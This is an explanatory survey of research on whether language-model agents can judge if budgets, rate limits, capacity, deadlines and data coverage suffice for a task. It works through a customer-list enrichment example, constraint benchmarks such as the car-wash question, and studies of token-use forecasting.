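# Can language-model agents judge whether a resource is enough for a task?

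## What it means for a resource to be enough

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and reads the result, until it finishes the task or something stops it. The functions it can call are its tools. Almost every action uses up some resource, such as money, calls to an outside service, computing time or disk space. When an agent picks a tool or a plan, it therefore has to judge whether the tool can do the job and whether there is enough of each resource the job will use.

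Research on how language-model agents judge whether a resource is enough is recent. Researchers have studied budgets and running time in some depth, but rate limits, storage and the completeness of data sources much less. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *BAGEN* that this judgement matters because an agent with no estimate of its own needs has no basis for deciding when to give up, when to ask for a larger allowance, or how to split its allowance between parts of the job.

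### Tokens, context windows and harnesses

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Providers usually charge by the token, and the output can include reasoning tokens that the user pays for but never sees. A model can also work with only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes this limit, the context window, as the model's working memory and puts it at one million tokens for most of the company's current models. Instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output all count toward it.

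The model only produces output. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls, keeps the history and enforces limits. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists budget control among the main aspects of building a harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) adds that the model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the whole history again at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the agent takes 50 turns. The history ends at 100,000 tokens, a tenth of a one-million-token context window. But the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and so on up to 100,000, for a total of 2.55 million. The run therefore fits in the context window but exceeds a budget of two million tokens.

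### Supply and demand

Supply is how much of a resource is available to the agent for the task. Demand is how much of it the task will use under the chosen plan. The resource is enough when

supply ≥ demand

and a sufficiency judgement is the decision whether this holds, with an acceptable chance of being wrong.

When a plan uses several resources, the inequality must hold for each one. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, write this as cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource i, where c is consumption up to time t and b is the amount allowed. Leftover money does not make up for missing hours. Whether the plan works depends on the resource that runs out first, which sets the binding limit.

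How much of a resource an agent needs depends on its plan as much as on the task. An agent that reads a whole table to find one column uses far more tokens than one that writes a short script to extract it. Ye and Tan note that input size is a poor guide to how much is needed, since a short question can need long reasoning and a long document may need only a simple conversion.

The agent also has to repeat this judgement as it works. Lin and colleagues write C for what the agent has used so far and R for what it still needs to use. With a total allowance B, the resource is enough if R ≤ B − C. A harness can calculate B − C exactly after each call returns. R has to be forecast, and language models often get that forecast wrong.

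### Five kinds of quantity

A budget is a stock, a fixed amount of money, tokens or calls that falls as the agent acts. The demand on it is the total used by everything the agent does. Lin and colleagues distinguish an internal budget, mainly the tokens the model generates, from an external budget of resources such as cash or inventory, which the agent commits through its actions in the world.

A rate limit caps requests or tokens per unit of time, so capacity returns after a wait, whereas a budget has to be refilled. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes both for the same service. On the "Start" tier, a customer can spend at most $500 a month, and separate caps apply to requests and tokens per minute. A customer who exceeds a per-minute cap can usually try again shortly, but one who reaches the spending cap has to wait until the next month or request a higher cap. Both refusals return error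 code 429, so an agent that checks only the code cannot tell whether the wait will be seconds or weeks. The service may also enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, in which case a burst of 60 fails even though it is within the per-minute limit.

Capacity limits how much of a resource a task can use at any one moment, so it is enough if it covers the task's peak demand. A job that writes 500 gigabytes over a day, deleting old files as it goes, may never need more than 20 gigabytes of disk. A language model's context window is also a capacity.

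Latency is the time an action takes to return a result. The agent has to compare the total time required with a deadline, which Ye and Tan convert into a duration, so a job that starts at two and is due at five has three hours. Actions can run in parallel, so the time required is the duration of the longest chain of actions that must wait for one another.

Coverage is the share of the items needed for a task that a source contains or a search has found. The agent does not use coverage up. The supply is the share the source can provide, and the demand is the share the task requires. Even a database of 200 million people has zero coverage of a list of 500 people if it contains none of them.

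### When the demand is uncertain

Planning researchers studied this problem well before language-model agents existed. *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (Bresina, Dearden and colleagues, 2013) describes it for Mars rovers, whose drives take more time and power when the wheels slip. The paper cites an estimate that the 1997 Pathfinder rover spent between 40% and 75% of its time idle because plans failed. But planning for bad luck every time lowers the average scientific return. In the paper's worked example, a cautious plan always earns 10 points of scientific value, while a more ambitious one earns nothing in the worst case, 32 on average and 100 in the best.

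A middle course is to require that the resource be enough with a stated probability α:

Pr(demand ≤ supply) ≥ α

This is a chance constraint, a method that dates from the 1950s. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) reviews it. Supply must be at least the α-quantile of demand, the level that demand stays at or below with probability α. If demand follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, supply must be at least μ + zσ, where z is about 1.64 for α = 95%. For example, a task that uses 100,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000, needs a supply of about 133,000 tokens. The extra 33,000 is the margin, which is supply minus estimated demand and protects against error in the estimate. With a supply of exactly 100,000, the agent would run out half the time. If occasional runs use several times the average,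 the normal formula gives too small a margin.

The right α depends on how much loss each kind of mistake causes. If each missing unit causes nine times as much loss as each surplus unit, the supply with the lowest expected loss is enough nine times in ten.

The requirement is harder to meet when several limits must hold at once. If five independent limits each hold with probability 95%, all five hold only 77% of the time. Geng and Xie give a standard remedy, which is to divide the permitted risk among the limits. For a total risk of 5% over five limits, each limit is allowed a 1% chance of failing. This keeps the total risk within 5% even if the limits are not independent, though it can require more supply than the task needs.

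Supply can be uncertain too. Anthropic describes its published rate limits as maximums and does not guarantee that a customer will always get that much.

### The steps of the judgement

The agent first has to notice that an amount matters. A user who asks it to "add job titles to this customer list" does not mention throughput. The agent then has to find the supply, which may be in documentation, in an account setting or known only to whoever set the task. The figure can differ between customers of the same service. People Data Labs, a company that sells data about people, allows free users 100 requests a minute and paying users 1,000 by default. Some systems provide this information directly. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for a whole task, shown to the model as a running countdown. Developers can also publish limits as machine-readable data.

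The next step is to estimate the demand. Exact counting only partly helps because, as OpenAI points out, the number of tokens in a request does not predict how many the model will generate in reply.

Supply and demand must then be in the same units, and counting both in tokens may not be enough, because the same token can count differently toward different limits. For example, Anthropic lets developers cache text that they send repeatedly. When a model rereads a cached token, the token costs about a tenth of the normal input price and, for most Anthropic models, does not count toward the per-minute input limit. It still takes up as much of the context window as any other token.

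The agent then compares the two amounts for each resource and leaves a margin. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% when several agents share a budget. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it protects only against errors up to about that size. For the 100,000-token task above, a reserve of 15% of the supply would be enough about four times in five.

The last step is to act on the answer by proceeding, changing the plan, asking for more, or stopping. An agent can do every earlier step correctly and still fail by carrying on when the resource is not enough. Discovering a shortage late can also limit the choices. Bresina and colleagues describe a backup system that needs to warm up before use, so a rover that discovers the shortage too late cannot switch to it.

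### An example with 40,000 records

A company has a list of 40,000 customers and wants an agent to add a job title to each, a task known as enrichment. The agent has eight hours and $100. It can use a service that accepts 60 requests a minute, one record per request, at $0.002 a request. The company needs titles for at least 95% of the list, or 38,000 records. The service is online, the agent has permission to use it, and it returns the right field, so it passes every yes/no check.

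The money is enough, since 40,000 requests cost $80. Throughput is too low, because eight hours at 60 requests a minute allow 28,800 requests, and the full list would take 11 hours and 7 minutes. Coverage also falls short, because the service holds only 92% of the records, or 36,800. Latency could reduce throughput further, to 30 requests a minute if each request takes two seconds and the agent sends them one at a time.

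An agent that starts anyway may see no sign of trouble for hours. At the deadline it has spent $57.60 and filled in about 26,500 records, 66% of the list. Ye and Tan propose tracking the largest fraction used of any resource, with a warning at a threshold such as 80%. When this agent has used 50% of its time, it has spent only 29% of its money. The warning comes after 6 hours and 24 minutes, when it has used 80% of its time. The plan was unworkable before the first request, but to see that, the agent has to estimate demand as well as record consumption.

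Retries raise the demand. If 5% of requests fail for temporary reasons and the agent resends them until they succeed, the job takes about 42,100 requests. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that unsuccessful requests still count toward its per-minute limits. Under such a rule, the run lengthens to 11 hours and 42 minutes. If the service also charges for failures, the cost rises to about $84. The $100 would still cover the job if up to one request in five failed.

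A missing record is different because no retry will find it. If an agent mistakes "not found" for a temporary fault and retries each of the 3,200 missing records three times, it sends 9,600 extra requests. These bring the bill to $99.20 without adding any titles. With a provider that charges only for matches, as People Data Labs does, the mistake would waste time but no money.

A batch endpoint is an address that accepts many records in one request. People Data Labs has one that raises the effective rate up to a hundredfold. The company caps each response at one megabyte and expects customers to hit the cap most often at 80 to 100 full records. If the service in the example worked the same way, the agent could send 800 requests of 50 records and finish in under 14 minutes, assuming the service answers promptly. The cost would not fall, because People Data Labs deducts credits for each successful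 record in a batch, as it does for single requests.

| Plan | Requests | Cost | Time at the rate limit | Records found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | | at most $100 | at most 8 h | at least 95% |
| One record per request | 40,000 | $80.00 | 11 h 7 min | 92% |
| The same, with 5% temporary failures | 42,105 | $84.21 | 11 h 42 min | 92% |
| No temporary failures, but three retries for each missing record | 49,600 | $99.20 | 13 h 47 min | 92% |
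| Batches of 50 records | 800 | $80.00 | 13 min | 92% |

With batching, the remaining limit is coverage, which the agent can't raise by running the same service faster or spending more on it. The agent may not know in advance that coverage is 92% and would have to test a sample. If 184 of 200 random records are found, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 96%, which doesn't settle whether coverage reaches 95%. A sample of 1,000 costs $2, and a result of 92% would nearly rule out 95%.

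The agent could then look for a second source that has at least 1,200 of the 3,200 missing records. With $20 left, it could afford to look up all 3,200 at up to $0.00625 each. If no such source exists, the agent should tell the company, before spending the $80, that the service can fill in at most 36,800 records, and ask whether 92% is enough.

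## How judging an amount differs from checking a yes/no constraint

The service in the customer-list example passed every yes/no check but still could not finish the job in eight hours. A yes/no constraint is a condition that an agent can check without estimating an amount. An agent needs only one fact to check whether it has permission, but to judge whether eight hours are enough, it needs an estimate of how many requests the job will take, a way to express requests and hours in the same unit, and a margin in case the estimate is wrong.

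Both checks end in a yes or a no, but when an agent judges an amount, its chance of making a mistake depends on how far apart supply and demand are. An agent whose estimates are off by up to 30% will still judge correctly when the supply is twice the demand, but it may judge wrongly when the supply is only 10% larger. A yes/no constraint such as permission has no such margin, so an agent can't make a mistake less likely by having more permission than it needs.

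Some of the most careful research on whether language models notice unstated requirements concerns yes/no constraints, so it is unclear how much the findings apply to amounts.

### Facts and numbers in planning languages

Researchers in automated planning had to build this distinction into their notation. A planning program reads a description of the available actions and the conditions each one requires. Many researchers write these descriptions in PDDL, a language Drew McDermott released in 1998. In its basic form, every condition is a proposition, such as "the truck is in Rome", which is either true or false. The planning competitions of 1998 and 2000 did not use numbers. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes the version that added them for the 2002 competition.

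In that version, a numeric condition always compares two expressions. One example is emptying a jug of water into a second jug, which the planner may do only if

capacity(jug 2) − amount(jug 2) ≥ amount(jug 1)

The left side is the supply of free space and the right side is the demand for it. After the action, the planner sets the amount in the first jug to zero and adds what it held to the second, so the next comparison uses the new amounts.

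Fox and Long also show how basic PDDL can represent fuel without numbers. Their example has three named fuel levels, "full", "half" and "empty", and each drive lowers the fuel by one level. A car with a full tank in Paris can just reach Rome by way of Berlin, because the trip takes two drives. Every condition is yes/no, yet the planner's routes stay within the fuel limit, because whoever wrote the description had already estimated the fuel use and set it at exactly one level per drive. A language-model agent often has to make that estimate itself.

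### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a post spread on social media in which a user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In a later test, only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated how common such failures are.

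The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) contains 500 everyday prompts. In 142 of them, an unstated constraint rules out an option that looks attractive, for instance because it is close, quick or cheap. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times and averaged 84.2% accuracy on those 142. Accuracy was lowest, at 61.5%, on presence constraints, where something, such as the car, has to be at the destination. It ranged from 81.7% to 93.3% on the other four kinds of constraint, such as a shop that does not offer the service or a tool that cannot do the job. An earlier version of the paper used a stricter score that required all ten answers to be right, and no model exceeded 75%. That score measures consistency as well as reasoning, so the revised paper relies on the share of correct answers.

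A model may correctly answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it picks driving whenever that is an option. To tell these explanations apart, Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, with two versions of each of 100 scenarios. The constraint applies in the "active" version, and a small edit takes it away in the "removed" version, for example by replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the better action in each version.

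Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the action that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint is absent. The model's selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is 1 for a model that follows the constraint exactly when it applies, and 0 for a model that always answers "drive", even though that model gets every active question right. The results for four of the ten models and for the human raters are below.

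| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models applied constraints that were not there, in 12% to 39% of trials. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the active questions but only fourth on selectivity. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the benchmark. Presence constraints were again the hardest to notice. Models respected them 73% of the time when they applied, compared with 92% to 100% for the other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

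Li and colleagues also calculated the exact probabilities that seven models with public weights gave to "walk" and "drive" at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In both cases the preference for walking faded smoothly with distance, and the constraint moved the whole curve towards driving. If the constraint alone determined the answer, a model would prefer to drive to the car wash at every distance. Qwen3-8B, for example, switched to driving at 200 metres for the car wash and at 1 kilometre for coffee. GPT-OSS-120B did prefer to drive to the car wash at every distance, but its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away.

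These models weighed a fixed requirement against the distance, as if it were one more consideration. When judging an amount, the answer should depend on the number, but it should switch from no to yes at the point where the supply equals what the task needs. An agent that only becomes a little more cautious when it has a budget will reject some plans that the budget covers and start others that it doesn't.

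Prompting did little to help. On HOB, telling GPT-5.4 to start by listing the necessary conditions raised its strict score by 9 points. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04 because the model applied more constraints that were absent. Of the twelve planned comparisons (three prompts on four models), only one showed a reliable gain, also of 0.04. Stating the missing requirement worked better for the models that most often overlooked it. It raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than an irrelevant clause of the same length. A general reminder to watch the budget could likewise make an agent more cautious without making it more accurate, though Li and colleagues did not test budgets.

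### Representing a constraint without using it

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) argue in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that when a model overlooks a constraint, it has represented the constraint internally but still answers as if it were absent. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect whether a constraint applied. The probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. However, the strength of the signal correlated only weakly with which answer the model favoured (0.13 and 0.22).

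The researchers then copied activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that left it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, copying the activations multiplied the odds of the right answer by roughly 600 on average, and had a much smaller effect when the constraint was absent. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect.

This evidence from two models is suggestive, but the probes may have detected differences in wording as well as the constraint itself. The study's accuracy figures closely resemble those for HOB's original pairs, so it probably used those pairs or similar ones. Li and colleagues report in *The Model Says Walk* that the two versions in those pairs differ in length by about ten words on average, and that only 4 of 100 pairs met their later standard for a minimal edit.

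The finding may also not extend to amounts. The car-wash question contains what a model needs to infer that the car must be there, but a request to fill in job titles does not include the number of tokens the task will take. There may be no number for a probe to find until the model has estimated it.

### Missing tools and impossible instructions

In the car-wash studies, models give advice, whereas an agent has to act. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a yes/no constraint in tool use. They had three strong models solve a set of tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that more than 94% of a sample of 283 were impossible. They then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if a required tool was missing. On average, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued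 in 23.5% of the tasks and the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, in 73.9%.

An agent can discover a missing tool by comparing the task with its list of tools. This requires no estimate, but the best model still made the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time. Judging an amount might be harder, since the agent must also estimate how much the task needs.

Some indirect evidence suggests that judging an amount differs from checking a yes/no constraint. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models 444 sets of writing instructions that no text could fully satisfy, and recorded which instructions each response followed. One set, for example, banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". The models avoided a forbidden word in 92.7% of cases and avoided digits in 69.5%. They met a required exact word count in only 3.2%, and wrote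 a sentence that correctly stated its own length in 3.0%.

Models often miss exact word counts even when all the instructions are compatible, so the low figures for exact counts do not show that the models chose to sacrifice them. The results also do not divide neatly into yes/no conditions and amounts. Avoiding a given letter is a yes/no condition, but the models managed it only 32.9% of the time, about as often as they wrote the right number of sentences. How much a model has to keep track of while it writes may matter more than whether the instruction contains a number.

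More importantly, Vasileva tested writing instructions, not resources. A word count is a target the model controls as it writes. It is not a supply that can run out, and the model does not have to forecast how much the task will use.

A smaller result suggests that close comparisons are difficult. In *Affordance 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a guessing game, one model answers yes/no questions about a hidden object. On a sample of 300 questions, its answers agreed with people's 98.0% of the time for material and 84.8% for size. The errors were concentrated in borderline size comparisons, and a question like "Is it made of metal?" has no such borderline for most objects.

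### Whether passing a constraint test is evidence about amounts

The case for treating the two abilities separately is short:

1. To judge whether a resource is enough, an agent has to estimate how much of it the task will use.
2. Tests of yes/no constraints never ask for such an estimate.
3. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent can judge whether a resource is enough.

Judging whether a resource is enough for a task requires, by definition, an estimate of how much the task will need. A rough estimate is enough to show that $100 will pay for one web search, but precision matters when the amount needed is close to the amount available.

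The second premise fits the tests above. The couch and the lamp are the closest to an exception, because weight is an amount. But a couch is far heavier than one person can carry and a lamp is far lighter, so a model can answer correctly without estimating either weight. The edit crosses the threshold by so much that it works like a change of fact.

Yes/no constraint tests provide some, though weak, evidence about whether a model can judge amounts. Both kinds of judgement begin with noticing an unstated requirement. A model that overlooks the need to bring the car may also overlook the need for enough throughput to process 40,000 records. Failing a constraint test is therefore more informative about a model's ability to judge amounts than passing one.

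Lin and colleagues score the two abilities separately. They ask an agent whether it can finish within the remaining budget and, if so, for a range that should contain the amount it still needs. A vague sense that a task is going badly might be enough to answer the first question, but not to give a range. Their training improved the yes/no answers but did not fix the ranges. They also found that the quality of a model's estimates was only weakly related to its task performance, so measuring performance is a poor substitute for testing the estimates directly.

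One objection is that the distinction disappears once the agent knows how much it needs and how much it has. If a job costs $80 and the budget is $100, the agent only has to check whether 80 is less than 100. Numeric conditions in PDDL work this way.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, provide some support for the objection. Their travel-planning benchmark includes 267 impossible trips. In 89 of them the user asks for a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist, in another 89 there is no flight on a required leg, and in the other 89 the budget is below the lowest possible cost. To get credit, an agent has to refuse and name the right cause. GPT-5.6 did so for 97.0% of the trips, failing on eight, so it was right on at least 81 of the 89 budget trips. The weakest of the 15 agents got credit for only 23.2% of the impossible trips.

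An amount is not always harder to judge than a fact. A strong agent can do well when it can look up prices and add them. The objection is right about the comparison itself, but it depends on someone having already supplied the amount the task needs. For a task such as fixing a fault in a large program, the agent cannot look up how many tokens it will use.

The comparison also doesn't account for the margin between the estimate and the limit. With a budget of $100, an estimate of $95 gives a yes, even if the estimate could easily be $10 too low.

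### Moving the supply across the threshold

A more direct test would keep the task fixed and change only the supply, from just below the demand to just above it. An agent that judges the amount correctly should go ahead in the second case but not in the first. By analogy with selectivity, a researcher could measure

T = Pr(proceed | supply just above demand) − Pr(proceed | supply just below demand)

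T is 0 for an agent that always proceeds and for one that always refuses. Testing more levels of supply would show at what level the agent's choice changes, and therefore what estimate of the requirement it is acting on. If a job costs $80 and an agent starts it whenever it has at least $50, the agent is acting as though the job cost $50.

Before running the test, the researcher has to know the true demand, which may mean running the task many times. If the demand varies between runs, the right switching point is the average demand plus the margin the agent needs. The researcher also has to rule out plans that need less of the resource, because an agent that proceeds with a small supply may have found one. The two levels of supply have to be close together, since a test that doubles the supply would miss moderate errors.

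*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Each action uses a set number of abstract units, and the agent has a fixed budget of them. In 115 of the tasks, searches that use few units cannot find the answer, so the agent needs a deep-research tool that uses 260. Including the other steps, the successful path uses about 322. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units, so only the first was too small. The agent used the deep-research tool in none of the 115 tasks at the lowest budget, one at the middle budget and three at the highest. Between the first two budgets, T was less than 0.01.

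GPT-5.4's choice thus hardly depended on whether it could afford the tool. This does not show that it misjudged the cost, because it called no tool in 64% to 79% of runs and may never have compared the price with the budget. Wu and colleagues distinguish staying within a budget from using the budget to make decisions. GPT-5.4 spent little in these tasks mainly because it stopped or answered early.

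The researchers also ran 72 tasks in which a search that used few units was enough, so the agent had no reason to spend more when its budget was larger. All three models they tested spent more anyway. As the budget rose from 90 to 480 units, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average spending rose from 116 to 248, and its use of the unnecessary deep-research tool rose from 1.4% of tasks to 19.4%. Gemini would have passed a test that checked only whether it responded to the budget, even though it did not adjust its spending to what the task needed.

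This evidence covers only one kind of quantity, with one run per task at each budget, and only GPT-5.4 was tested with the threshold on tasks that needed deep research. Newer models may behave differently. Qi and colleagues also include budgets above and below the cost of a trip, but they score possible and impossible trips separately, so we can't tell from their scores whether an agent would change its answer if only the budget changed.

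No published study appears to run the threshold test on all five kinds of quantity. For the list of 40,000 customers, such a test might use these values. In each row, the other resources would have to be ample so that only one limit determines the answer.

| Quantity | What the job requires | Just too little | Just enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $80, at $0.002 a record | $76 | $84 |
| Rate limit | 83.3 requests a minute, to finish in eight hours | 79 a minute | 88 a minute |
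| Capacity | 400 megabytes of storage, at 10 kilobytes a record | 380 megabytes | 420 megabytes |
| Latency | 11 h 7 min, at one second a request, sent one at a time | a deadline of 10 h 33 min | a deadline of 11 h 40 min |
| Coverage | 95% of the records | a source with 93% | a source with 97% |

In the first four rows, the researcher can tell the agent the supply, so a wrong answer points to a poor estimate of demand or a failure to act on it. For coverage, the company has already set the demand at 95%, and the agent has to estimate the supply by sampling the source. The agent would need to sample several hundred records to tell 93% from 97% reliably, so the test would also measure whether it knows how much to check before deciding.

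## Predicting how many tokens a task will use

An agent has to forecast how many tokens a task will take before it has finished the task once, whereas a researcher can measure this by running the task many times. Most of the evidence comes from software repair, where researchers can rerun a task and check the result automatically.

### Why the same task can use different amounts

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with tests that show whether a repair works. Each model attempted each fault four times. The run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Token use also varied most from run to run on the faults that took the most tokens on average.

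The extra tokens rarely improved the result. Accuracy rose slightly between the run that used the fewest tokens and the run that used the next fewest, then levelled off. In the runs that used many tokens, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

Human ratings of difficulty help only a little in predicting token use. Software developers estimated how long a person would take to fix each fault. Of the faults they put at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens to fix than the average fault they put at over an hour. An estimate for one model also may not suit another, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

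Much of the token total comes from the history, which the harness resends at every turn. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. If one stretch of a run adds g tokens to the history and n calls follow it, those calls use n × g extra input tokens. A 10,000-token file adds 300,000 tokens if 30 calls follow, but only 20,000 if two do. To forecast the total, an agent therefore has to predict how much it will read and how many calls will follow each reading.

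A small accident can therefore greatly increase the number of tokens a task uses. In one run that Ouyang and colleagues describe, Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long document. The first call took in 129,714 tokens and produced the answer, but the agent could not save it because a placeholder file with the same name already existed. Sorting out the files took five more calls, and the model read the document again in each one. These calls used about 656,000 tokens, or 83% of the run's total. The agent could not have learned about the placeholder from the question.

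### The cost of failed attempts

An agent that fails and tries again uses tokens on both attempts. Suppose that each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The first attempt always takes place, the second takes place with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

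so the expected cost per success is c/p. If an attempt uses 300,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, each success takes 750,000 tokens on average.

In *When Is Smaller Greener?*, Siraj and Barbati (2026) show that the ratio of expected cost to chance of success stays the same if the agent gives up after a fixed number of attempts, because giving up lowers both in the same proportion. They credit the measure to Erol and colleagues, who called it the cost-of-pass.

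The formula gives only an average, so an agent that has to be fairly sure of finishing needs more tokens than that. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87% with four attempts and 92% with five. A 90% chance of finishing therefore requires enough tokens for five attempts, which is 1.5 million, or twice the average.

It also shows how a model that uses less energy per step can use more per completed task. Siraj and Barbati compare a model that gets each step right 95% of the time with one that gets it right 99% of the time but uses ten times as much energy per step. On a task of 20 steps, all of which must succeed, the less reliable model completes 36% of attempts and the more reliable one 82%. The less reliable model then uses about a quarter as much energy per success as the other. Beyond 55 steps, it uses more energy per success. The same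 calculation applies to money or tokens.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, its success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts 2c per success. But if the agent tries each task up to three times, the real figure is 4c, because it uses all three attempts on every task it can't solve. In the study by Bai and colleagues, all eight models failed on 100 of the 500 faults, and another attempt at those would probably have used more tokens without succeeding.

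Models also generally used more tokens on these 100 faults than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. A company that estimates c only from successful runs will therefore set its budgets too low.

### Estimates made before the agent starts

Bai and colleagues also tested whether agents could predict their own token use. They let each agent use its usual tools to inspect the code and run preliminary commands, but told it to produce an estimate instead of a repair. The agent had to divide the job into stages and estimate input tokens, output tokens and total cost. The prompt included one example worked out by a human. Each model made three predictions for each of the 500 faults.

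The estimates were only loosely related to the agents' actual token use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so the estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation in actual use. Input tokens were harder to predict than output tokens for every model except Kimi-K2, which had a correlation of 0.38. Such estimates may help identify tasks that are likely to use many tokens, but they are too rough to show whether a particular task will fit a given budget.

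Every model also tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. The predictions stayed within a narrow range even when actual use ran into the millions. The harness could not make these estimates exact by multiplying them by a constant, because they were noisy as well as low. Multiplying by ten, for example, would work only if an agent's estimates were always a tenth of the true amount.

Making the estimate uses tokens too. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens for the estimate as for the repair task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 32% as many. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens for the estimate as for the task, and still did not make the best predictions.

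### Forecasts made during a run

An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its forecasts could improve. Ouyang and colleagues compared two ways of using that information. In one, the model reads the record of its run so far and estimates how many more tokens it will need. The other, TokenCast, is a set of small statistical models trained on logs of past runs, and it doesn't use a language model. It updates its forecast after every call the agent makes, based on measures such as the size of the latest input, the number of unfinished items on the agent's plan and the number of calls without progress.

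They collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models, covering software repair, search, exam questions and questions about long documents. The table gives the average error in tokens for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows the error from always predicting the median of past runs.

| Forecast | Average true amount | TokenCast | Agent's own estimate | Median of past runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
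| Total, before the start | 475,600 | 144,000 | 152,000 | 179,000 |
| Remainder, during the run | 286,300 | 80,000 | 126,000 | 130,000 |

Before a run started, neither method had a clear advantage. The agent's own estimate had the smaller average error in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and task type, and TokenCast did in the other 11. During the run, TokenCast was more accurate in all 24. GPT-5.4 could read everything it had done so far, but it made little use of the information that TokenCast drew from the same record. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were hardly better than the median of past runs.

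The researchers also asked for 90% ranges, which should contain the true amount nine times in ten. Before the task started, TokenCast's ranges contained the true amount 82.0% of the time and the agent's own ranges 52.7%, but TokenCast's were about twice as wide. Part of TokenCast's advantage comes from calibration, because the researchers used past errors to widen its ranges but not the agent's. A developer who kept a record of an agent's errors could widen the agent's ranges in the same way.

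TokenCast depends on logs of similar work. On a kind of task it had not seen, its error in forecasting the remaining tokens was 47% larger than that of the agent's own estimate. With 20 example tasks of the new kind, its error was 15% smaller than the agent's. An agent's own estimate is therefore most useful for unfamiliar work without logs.

TokenCast also takes less computing than asking the agent for estimates, at about 33 milliseconds per run. The researchers replayed 288 logged runs under seven budgets and stopped a run when its forecast exceeded the budget. TokenCast used 21.3% fewer tokens than a simple cut-off, which lets every run continue until it reaches the budget, and just as many runs reached their recorded end. With the agent's own estimates, the runs used an average of 134,000 tokens, compared with 215,000 under the simple cut-off, but making the estimates took another 166,000,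 for a total of 300,000. The replay counted a run as complete when it reached its recorded end, whether or not it had repaired the fault.

### Asking for a range at every turn

Lin and colleagues provide the most detailed test of whether agents know how much more they need. In their method, rollout-replay, the agent first carries out a task with no budget while the researchers log each turn, how much it used and the final outcome. They then show the same model the log up to some turn, with a summary of what each turn used, and state a budget. The model has to give a range for the amount still needed, or answer "impossible" if it thinks the task can no longer succeed within the budget. The researchers repeat the question for every turn except the last. They know the right answer because the run is already over.

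Suppose a successful run used 2,000 tokens, 800 of them in the first two turns. After turn two, the true remaining amount R is 1,200. The score for a range from L to H is

score = 1 − (H − L)/R, if R lies between L and H

and zero if R lies outside the range, if the formula gives a negative number or if the model answers "impossible". A range of 1,000 to 1,400 contains 1,200 and is 400 wide, so it scores 1 − 400/1,200 = 0.67. A range of 900 to 1,100 scores zero because it misses by 100 tokens. A range of 600 to 1,800 also scores zero, even though it contains the right answer, because it is as wide as the amount itself.

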